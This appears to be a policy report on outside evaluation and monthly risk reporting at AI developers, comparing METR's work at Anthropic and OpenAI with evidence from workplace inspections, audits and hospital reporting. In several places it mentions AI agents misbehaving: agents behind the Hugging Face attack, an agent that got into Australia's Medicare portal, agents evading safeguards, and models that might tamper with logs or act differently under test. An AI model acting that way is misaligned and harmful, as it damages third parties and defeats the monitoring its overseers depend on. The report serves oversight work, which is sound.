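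A public version can also mislead without containing anything false. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders checking a monthly report should compare its public and private versions as well as check the facts in each.

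### Audits or better evidence?

People who want companies to report on automated research disagree about what to ask for. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), Ball doubted that officials could write good safety standards for such a new activity, so he preferred to leave the details to the companies. But he thought it a serious weakness that nobody verified whether companies followed their own published plans. He compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without having an auditor check them.

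Ball estimates that audit fees average less than 0.10% of a listed company's revenue, though he made the estimate with an AI tool and checked it only roughly. At that rate, an AI developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay up to $20 million a year. In November he supported requiring the largest companies to embed outside evaluators, publish worrying incidents even if they caused no harm, and undergo audits. He opposed a ban on using AI to improve AI.

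Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing and verifying. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general for an auditor to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She wants outsiders to work more like scientists than accountants, investigating the big questions and producing new evidence.

Whether audits are premature depends largely on how specific the claims are. An auditor can do little with "our monitoring is robust", but somebody with the logs could test "no agent had unmonitored internet access in October" in a day or two. Monthly reports full of claims this specific would be worth auditing now, even while the larger questions stay open. They would do less for Cotra's purpose, because a company can accurately report every figure it collects without collecting the important one.

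### How METR examined four companies

METR has the most experience of checking these companies from outside. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess each company regularly as a whole, instead of examining one model at launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first attempt, the Frontier Risk Report, whose assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

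Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly their models were improving. METR ran its own tests, including eight open-ended tasks such as hacking METR's own infrastructure. It also drew on incidents that companies had reported privately, and organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

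METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report about the industry. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication and could comment on it, but had no right to approve the text. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

The public report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR said that, except where noted, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions. This works a little like an auditor's opinion, since readers who can't see the evidence at least know whether the assessor thinks the gaps matter. METR itself decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

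METR acknowledged the other weaknesses. Any company could have withdrawn at any point before approving its information, and METR would not have disclosed it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and said that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which a regulator would probably want.

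### Reviewing a company's own report

METR also reviews reports that companies write themselves. In its review of 8 May, METR (2026) found that the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people estimate such things. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

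Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the section drew heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the survey itself. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. An outside review can therefore be sharply critical without settling whether a company is keeping too much secret.

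### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough check so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, headcount, spending on agents, internal surveys, and counts of code changes. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed beforehand. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR collected data for METR and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

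The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025, which gave the ratio of 1.9. After also considering the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

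The result depends a good deal on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier results were understated or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

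METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace doubled, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. The team did not fully agree on these estimates, though most of the staff involved thought the pace had doubled.

According to METR, the estimate could be too low if growth has picked up further in recent months, or if the index misses some of the models' practical effects. It could be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. METR found no obvious limit that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times as it learned more.

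The full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it. METR could say that the report had been redacted and describe the gaps. It also admitted that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal on such an important question.

Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, so readers should probably keep their estimates close to the published range.

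Ball also mentions scepticism from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both competitors of Anthropic. The objections were that the public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that spending on computing power was growing even faster than the models' abilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Ball replies that much of the research now runs on the computing power used to operate models, which every leading company has expanded enormously. On that view, AI is speeding up the research, but only as fast as the company can pay for the computing power.

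Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that METR did not say which tests it used, and that success on tasks a computer can mark is little evidence of the other abilities that research needs. He also calls METR closely tied to the industry and says Anthropic commissioned the report. Anthropic did start the process and invite METR. But METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though it accepts access to the companies' models and free use of them.

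The timing was also awkward, because METR published on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. Rapid progress worries regulators but may appeal to investors, so it isn't obvious whether a company would want such a finding to show faster or slower progress.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had itself disclosed in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, Anthropic had not found that any current model met the threshold and was still evaluating the data. The company also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. Cotra thought,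 based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Investors can sue over false or missing information in an S-1, which encourages companies to mention every risk they can think of, so some of Anthropic's filing may be legal caution. Still, its admission that it might notice an acceleration late is the kind of information a monthly risk report should contain. Anthropic disclosed it in this case because it wanted to sell shares.

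### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait for such information, since they don't need to negotiate access for each assessment. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models as still off limits. The exception for privileged information could matter if staff start to discuss awkward risks mainly with lawyers present.

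Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest do a narrow investigation and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this lowest level for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and tests of whether models behave as intended.

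OpenAI later chose four organisations, and ITPro describes their work:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It can see selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
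- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI performs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience, so this is closer to a research partnership than to an outside check.

None of these assignments covers a company's whole monthly report. METR's work on monitoring would help check the list of failed safeguards, but nobody is explicitly assigned to check whether the list of internal models is complete or whether staff carried out the decisions in the minutes.

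Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Critics say the company has not provided it, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a story from the American network NPR published by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

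OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they have a way to get official statements about what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply answers part of the objection, but an engineer who wants to report a problem quietly will still be put off if OpenAI has to join the conversation, even if it readily approves the request. Messages matter because they show when people knew something. In the wiki incident, outsiders argued over how long OpenAI had known about its agents' activity, and a search of internal messages might have settled that in an afternoon. Such a search could also expose a lot of private conversation, so a company might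 reasonably allow searches on a named incident rather than unlimited reading.

OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back an "awkward overpromise". His dismissal gives him reason to be critical, but he knows better than most what evaluators need to see.

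Commercial ties are harder to fix. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, but it can't assess internal models without their developers' permission, which is surely a kind of operational dependence. Accenture is a consulting company, so it has more to gain than a charity does from staying on good terms with a leading AI developer. In both programmes, the developer chooses its own evaluators. Experts raised concerns about this with Reuters, and an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests it can matter a great deal.

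### Could anyone keep up with a monthly schedule?

| METR's work | Started | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 (date of the version reviewed) | 12 March | 29 |
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 February | 19 May | 92 |
| Pilot at OpenAI, with Redwood Research | 21 July | 22 October | 93 |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic | 12 August | 5 November | 85 |

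The three investigations each took about three months from start to publication. At Anthropic, METR published a week after the work ended. At OpenAI, the work lasted three weeks, and a broad summary of the 61-page private report came out ten weeks later. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators had no right to reveal that it had done so.

The review of the sabotage report was much faster because METR (2026) was checking a finished document and Anthropic had shared an unredacted copy. That is encouraging for a monthly schedule, but 29 days looks faster than typical. METR published its review of the August 2026 Risk Report's misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. By then, the 15 July models discussed in the second review were 113 days old.

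If outsiders fully assessed every monthly report at this pace, two or three more would arrive before they finished the first. More staff would help. The Anthropic assessment took about 27 person-weeks, so finishing a similar one within a month would take six or seven people, about the size of METR's new team there. Covering four developers would take about 26 people. But few people have the necessary skills, and the companies' own staff would have to answer evaluators' questions all year.

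Spot checks are more realistic. Suppose a monthly report contains 40 claims that can be checked against records, and one of the claims is false. An embedded evaluator who checks five claims at random has a one in eight chance of finding the false one. If every monthly report contains one false claim, the evaluator has an 80% chance of catching at least one within a year. This works only if the company can't predict or influence which claims the evaluator picks.

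Redaction would still be a bottleneck. The companies in the four-company pilot had a week to comment on the draft, which is almost a quarter of a month. A company and its evaluator could agree in advance on the types of information that always stay confidential, then discuss only new types. The evaluator could then publish a short letter with each monthly report, listing the claims it tested, the results, and any records it requested but did not receive. Longer investigations, such as METR's at Anthropic, could continue on their own schedules.

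## Has regular review and reporting made other hazardous work safer?

No known study has tested a weekly internal review together with a monthly external report in any industry, so the evidence comes from similar practices, such as inspections, audits, published safety records, routine meetings and checklists. Researchers have also tested random spot checks in an experiment on factories. Outside checks and well-publicised safety records have the best support. In the main studies of workplaces and mines, they reduced injuries by 3% to 13%. The evidence for internal meetings is weaker, and few studies have tested how often any of these practices needs to happen.

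### Inspections by outsiders

California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not chosen. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than expected from the comparison firms (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that inspections reduced sales or employment, or put firms out of business.

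The comparison wasn't fully random, because the researchers didn't have the list California had picked from and had to find uninspected firms of the same type in the same region. The Department of Labor's review of the research, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence as moderate for this reason. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more credible, but something else could still explain part of the difference.

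A larger federal programme allowed a properly randomised test. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law in much of the United States, used lotteries to choose which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a study by the same three researchers of 13,251 workplaces that entered the lotteries between 2001 and 2010. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. Among workplaces that OSHA inspected, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

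Johnson, Levine and Toffel later reported a larger effect from the same programme in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The 4% estimate is probably too low, since OSHA inspected about a quarter of the workplaces not selected in the lottery within three years. But the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss in favour of a larger estimate. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so each serious injury avoided cost it roughly $4,250 on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher.

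### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Private auditors, unlike OSHA's inspectors, often depend on the firms they inspect for future work. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year.

The audit system had strict rules, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

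In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

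Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a perfect score. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had presumably never taken the measurements.

Auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass under the new arrangement. Some worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement is unlikely to be due simply to the experiment attracting better auditors. The plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which were most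 at risk of action by the regulator.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeated measurements and accuracy bonuses together, so nobody can say which mattered most. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. Still, compulsory rotation and the threat of decertification had not kept the auditors honest.

The audits that Illinois will require of AI developers from 2028 share part of the old system's weakness. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor and can presumably choose a different one the next year.

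### Publishing safety records

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded by requiring mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to include their safety violations in their quarterly and annual reports. Most of them also had to announce any order about imminent danger within four business days. A government website already published all of this information, usually within 24 hours of an inspection, but few people looked there.

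Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines covered by the rule with other American mines. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. But coal miners also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

This is probably because investors began to notice. A company's share price fell by an average of 0.41% when it announced an imminent danger order, and mutual funds reduced their holdings in quarters with such announcements. Funds that advertised socially responsible investment sold the most. Managers now had to explain to shareholders what they could once have ignored on a government website.

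Public anger after the disaster could also have affected large listed companies more than small private ones. Christensen and colleagues tested this using a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but covered every mine. The two groups responded to that law in the same way, which makes anger a less likely explanation. But the study can't separate the effect of the quarterly reports from that of the announcements of imminent danger, because the same law introduced both.

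Publicizing violations at one workplace can also reduce violations at others. From 2009, OSHA issued a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Apart from the publicity, workplaces just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, so comparing them is close to an experiment. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that other workplaces had fewer violations after a press release. Those in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

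Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* estimated 40 or more, but it reported the same 73% reduction at neighbouring workplaces. That reduction therefore looks much more reliable than the comparison with inspections.

Employers improved only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that publicity gives workers something to bargain with, which is little use to those without bargaining power. This suggests that a published risk report will change little at an AI developer unless staff, customers, investors or officials can penalize the developer for a bad one.

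The record from hospitals is longer and less encouraging. Reformers often cite New York's decision to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery as a success. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, the rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992. But there was no control group, and Ghali and colleagues found in 1997 that bypass deaths had also fallen in Massachusetts, which did not publish such figures.

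Better-controlled research has been less favourable. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* describes a trial that randomised the release of hospitals' quality figures and found no significant improvement in care for heart attacks or heart failure. In *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance*, Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021) reviewed two decades of research because earlier results had been inconsistent.

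*The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* describes two ways publication could, in theory, improve care. Patients can move to better hospitals, or hospitals can see where they are weak and improve. *Mandatory quality reports in Germany from the hospitals' point of view* cites a 2008 review by Fung and colleagues, which found that publication prompts hospitals to start improvement work, but found no consistent effect on which hospitals people chose or on how well treatment worked. An AI company could likewise list a dozen new safety projects every month without its work becoming safer.

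Publishing figures can also lead hospitals to avoid the patients most likely to die. An AI company could similarly run its riskiest experiments where the report's definitions don't cover them.

### Counting incidents without preventing them

Hospitals have also spent decades asking staff to report errors and near misses. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, this practice assumes that many near misses usually come before a serious accident and share its causes, and that the people who saw a near miss know details they will soon forget. The low reporting threshold that Delaney and colleagues want for AI developers is based on the same assumptions.

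Most incidents go unreported. *Incident reporting systems* cites a Canadian comparison in which staff had reported only 15% of the incidents that researchers found in patients' records. A reporting system also lacks a denominator, because it records how many incidents staff reported but not how many chances there were for one to occur.

Incomplete reporting makes trends very hard to interpret. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a month and its staff report 15% of them, so outsiders see 15. The company then makes reporting easier and its research safer. Incidents fall to 80, but staff now report 30% of them, so outsiders see 24. Reported incidents have risen by 60% even though actual incidents have fallen by 20%, and a manager worried about the reported figure might quietly make reporting harder again.

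Many reports also lead to no action. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites earlier research in which only 3% of reported incidents resulted in a written recommendation for preventing a recurrence. Some reports probably needed no recommendation, but such a low share suggests that staff were mostly filing them away.

Hospitals have become safer in some respects, such as infections, but preventable harm is still common. A 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals found it in 7% of stays. This figure doesn't show how much harm there would have been without incident reporting, which has had individual successes. But there is little evidence that collecting reports is enough to make hospitals safe.

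### Meetings and checklists

Among well-studied practices, the hospital safety huddle most closely resembles a weekly risk review. Staff from different roles meet briefly, usually every day, to discuss what might harm patients and who will deal with it.

Franklin and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of huddles, and *Feasibility and implementation of a daily safety brief at a children's hospital-in-a-hospital* summarises the findings as generally positive. However, most of the studies compared a ward before and after it introduced huddles, without a comparison ward. This design can make almost any remedy look more effective than it is. If a ward starts huddles after an unusually bad few months, the next few months will probably be better even if the huddles do nothing.

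More recent findings are mixed. *Structured shift huddle training and its influence on nurses’ knowledge, safety awareness* mentions favourable results in intensive care and surgery, but also evaluations in which safety culture barely changed. Lamming, Montague and colleagues (2021), in *Fidelity and the impact of patient safety huddles on teamwork*, add that hospitals use the word "huddle" for different things, and that researchers have paid too little attention to whether staff hold the meetings as planned. If a study finds no effect, the reason may therefore be that staff seldom held the meetings.

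Surgical checklists show how a promising routine can lose its effect when it becomes compulsory. Before an operation, the team stops to confirm things such as the patient's identity, the site of the incision and whether anyone has a concern. A 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced a World Health Organization checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. A 2015 randomised trial by Haugen and colleagues at two Norwegian hospitals also found a large fall in complications.

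The Canadian province of Ontario then tried surgical checklists on a much larger scale, requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach and colleagues examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both changes.

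Supporters of checklists replied that three months was too short, and that many Ontario teams had received little training and may have ticked the boxes without having the conversation. This is plausible, since the hospitals that volunteered for the earlier research wanted the checklist to work. But a regulator would face the same situation as Ontario. Hospitals there reported very high rates of use, so anyone who judged the programme by its official reports would have called it a success.

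A review can also fail because people skip it. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch 16 days earlier. NASA's rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day during a flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the team met only five times, and not at all over the holiday weekend just after launch.

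The day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the shuttle. They asked three times for images of the wing in orbit but never got any. Managers already regarded foam as a maintenance problem, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, which they couldn't do without the images.

Daily meetings would have given the engineers more chances to object, but the managers hearing them had largely made up their minds. The burden of proof probably mattered more than the number of meetings. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts puts that burden on the people who want to continue. Outsiders can check the number of meetings much more easily than they can check who bears the burden of proof, and a company could state in its monthly report how many weekly reviews it had held.

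### Does doing it more often help?

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat that doubled the rate of government inspections at a group of polluting plants, with the extra inspections assigned at random. The plants complied with pollution rules only slightly more often.

The extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants. When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and to those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The researchers estimated that inspections the regulator chose would reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Johnson and colleagues similarly think OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would help most.

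In Gujarat, random checks on auditors worked well, but random inspections of plants, tested at the same time, did not. False readings were common, so a random check had a good chance of finding one, and an auditor with several clients had to worry about all of them. Extreme polluters were rare, so most random inspections missed them. The same distinction could apply to an AI company. Random checks suit the claims in its monthly report, while a search for dangerous experiments should start with the ones that show warning signs.

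Banking provides the best evidence that frequency matters. American law requires regulators to examine most banks on site every 12 months, but smaller banks in good condition can wait 18 months. In a 2014 study, Rezende and Wu compared banks just above and just below the size limit. Banks examined more often lost less money on bad loans and made more profit.

An unintended cut in the supervision of savings and loan institutions also suggests that regular examination reduces risk. In 1983, the office that supervised these institutions in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. Examinations became less frequent. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the institutions then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. The office had also lost its examiners' experience, so less frequent examinations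 may not explain the whole effect.

Examinations also become less useful as they age. Cole and Gunther found in 1998 that once an examiner's rating was more than about six months old, a statistical model using the bank's regular financial reports usually better predicted whether the bank would fail. This is some of the strongest support for combining occasional deep examinations with frequent, simpler reports. The reports work for banks because every bank measures its loans and losses in much the same way and examiners can check the figures on their next visit.

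More frequent reporting can do harm if it makes managers think only about the next report. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam studied American companies between 1950 and 1970, when many moved from annual to half-yearly or quarterly financial reports, and found that companies cut investment considerably after they began reporting more often. However, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no material change in investment when the UK made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007, or when it dropped the requirement in 2014. Many of the British reports could be brief and descriptive, which may be why they did less harm. Safety staff at an AI company who owe a report every month might similarly choose work that shows results within a month.

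American nuclear power stations once had to send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a monthly report on how long each reactor had run, how much power it had produced, and why it had shut down. In 2004, the commission gave operators a standard way to remove this requirement from their licences. It reasoned that the reports were an unnecessary burden because it could get the information it needed from other sources. Operators that dropped the reports agreed to submit the operating data every quarter through an industry database.

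This matters for any proposal to require monthly reports from AI developers, but the two situations differ. Nuclear operators still had to notify the Commission of many events within hours and follow up with written reports, and the Commission stationed its own inspectors at every plant. AI developers also have to report some incidents quickly, but the legal definitions of those incidents are narrow, and no AI regulator is known to station inspectors inside a developer. A monthly report adds little when an inspector is already on site, but considerably more when it is the only regular source of information.

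### Which conditions hold in AI research

Most of the successful programmes had a checker who did not depend on the organisation being checked. AI research only partly meets this condition. METR takes no payment from developers, but developers still choose their own embedded evaluators, whereas the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random.

A bad result also needs to have consequences for the company. OSHA could impose penalties, mining companies lost investors, and Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Johnson's draft cites a study by Shimshack and Ward in which environmental inspections that ended in a fine reduced violations across a whole state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. The American state laws on AI penalise bad reporting and breaches of a developer's framework, but not dangerous research itself. Their fines would matter much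 less to a leading AI developer than losing electricity would to a textile factory.

Pressure from staff might partly make up for this. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other work, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. But OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, which suggests that this power has limits.

Measurable outcomes are what AI research lacks most. Inspectors can count injuries, and engineers can measure factory emissions. AI developers can count the times an agent evades a safeguard, but nobody knows how closely that count tracks the risk of a catastrophe. The mining and OSHA results are persuasive because researchers could look at injuries as well as compliance. In Ontario, compliance looked excellent while outcomes hardly changed, and a similar failure at an AI company might go unnoticed.

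Reliable data may be easier to get in AI research than in Gujarat, where it took a second team with its own instruments. An AI company's records come mainly from its own software, but an outsider with enough access could rerun tests or compare a report with the original logs. Some embedded evaluators may now be able to do this. However, a capable agent could tamper with the logs or behave better when it detects a test, a problem that factory inspectors don't face.

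### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The most basic problem is that researchers measured common harms, while people worry about AI mainly because of rare and enormous ones. Success in reducing common harms doesn't guarantee success in preventing rare ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had treated its falling personal injury rate as evidence that the refinery's processes were safe. That rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with explosions. An AI company could make the same mistake if it reported fewer edited tests every month and took this as evidence that it was unlikely to lose control of a model.

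It would also be very hard to find out whether the practice worked. Suppose each AI developer has an average of four serious incidents a year, and regular reviews prevent 10% of them, roughly what inspections achieved in California. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need about 370 company-years of data with reviews, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but there are only a handful of leading developers. A study could realistically detect only a very large effect. If reviews prevented half of all incidents, for example, about 12 company-years in each group would be enough.

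Safety inspectors also know what to look for. A missing guardrail is dangerous for the same reason every year, and regulators have long lists of such hazards from past accidents. AI reviewers have had much less time to learn which warning signs matter. Because the models keep changing, a reviewer can follow a good procedure every week and still be checking for outdated problems.

The size of the industry matters too. OSHA's press releases worked largely by frightening neighbouring employers, and its inspections covered thousands of workplaces, many of them careless and easy to improve. A few rich AI companies with specialist safety teams may have fewer easy improvements left. But they watch each other closely, so one company's embarrassing report could affect all its rivals.

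AI research is easier to review than other hazardous work in some ways. A mine inspector sees a few days of work each year, whereas software can record almost everything an AI agent does. When staff discover a new kind of misbehaviour, they can search old logs for it, as OpenAI did when it found that one of its agents had got into Australia's Medicare portal weeks earlier. Hospitals cannot replay past operations in this way. Reviews of AI research could therefore catch more than we would expect from the figures for mines and factories, provided that the company keeps the logs and someone has the time and authority to search them.

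## Has it made AI development safer so far?

No known study has compared AI developers, or teams within one developer, with and without regular risk reviews. The most useful evidence comes from a few occasions in 2026 when OpenAI stopped or changed its work. On one occasion, it stopped work before any known harm, based on test results and a rule written in advance. More often, it acted after its agents had done something they shouldn't have.

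### What made OpenAI stop

The restrictions on Astra are the best example of a review working as intended. In early August, several days of internal tests showed large gains in the model's coding and cybersecurity skills. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from these results and experts' views that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development, as its Preparedness Framework required.

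OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand, and it treated an unclear result as a reason for caution. But new test results prompted the decision, so the case supports event-triggered reviews more than weekly ones. OpenAI had also traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents less than three weeks earlier, and it might have interpreted the same results less cautiously in June.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the two-week training pause in August to the attack and to the evidence about Astra, and doesn't mention a scheduled review. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI had already stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and had then checked each workload before letting it resume. It restarted its largest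 training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

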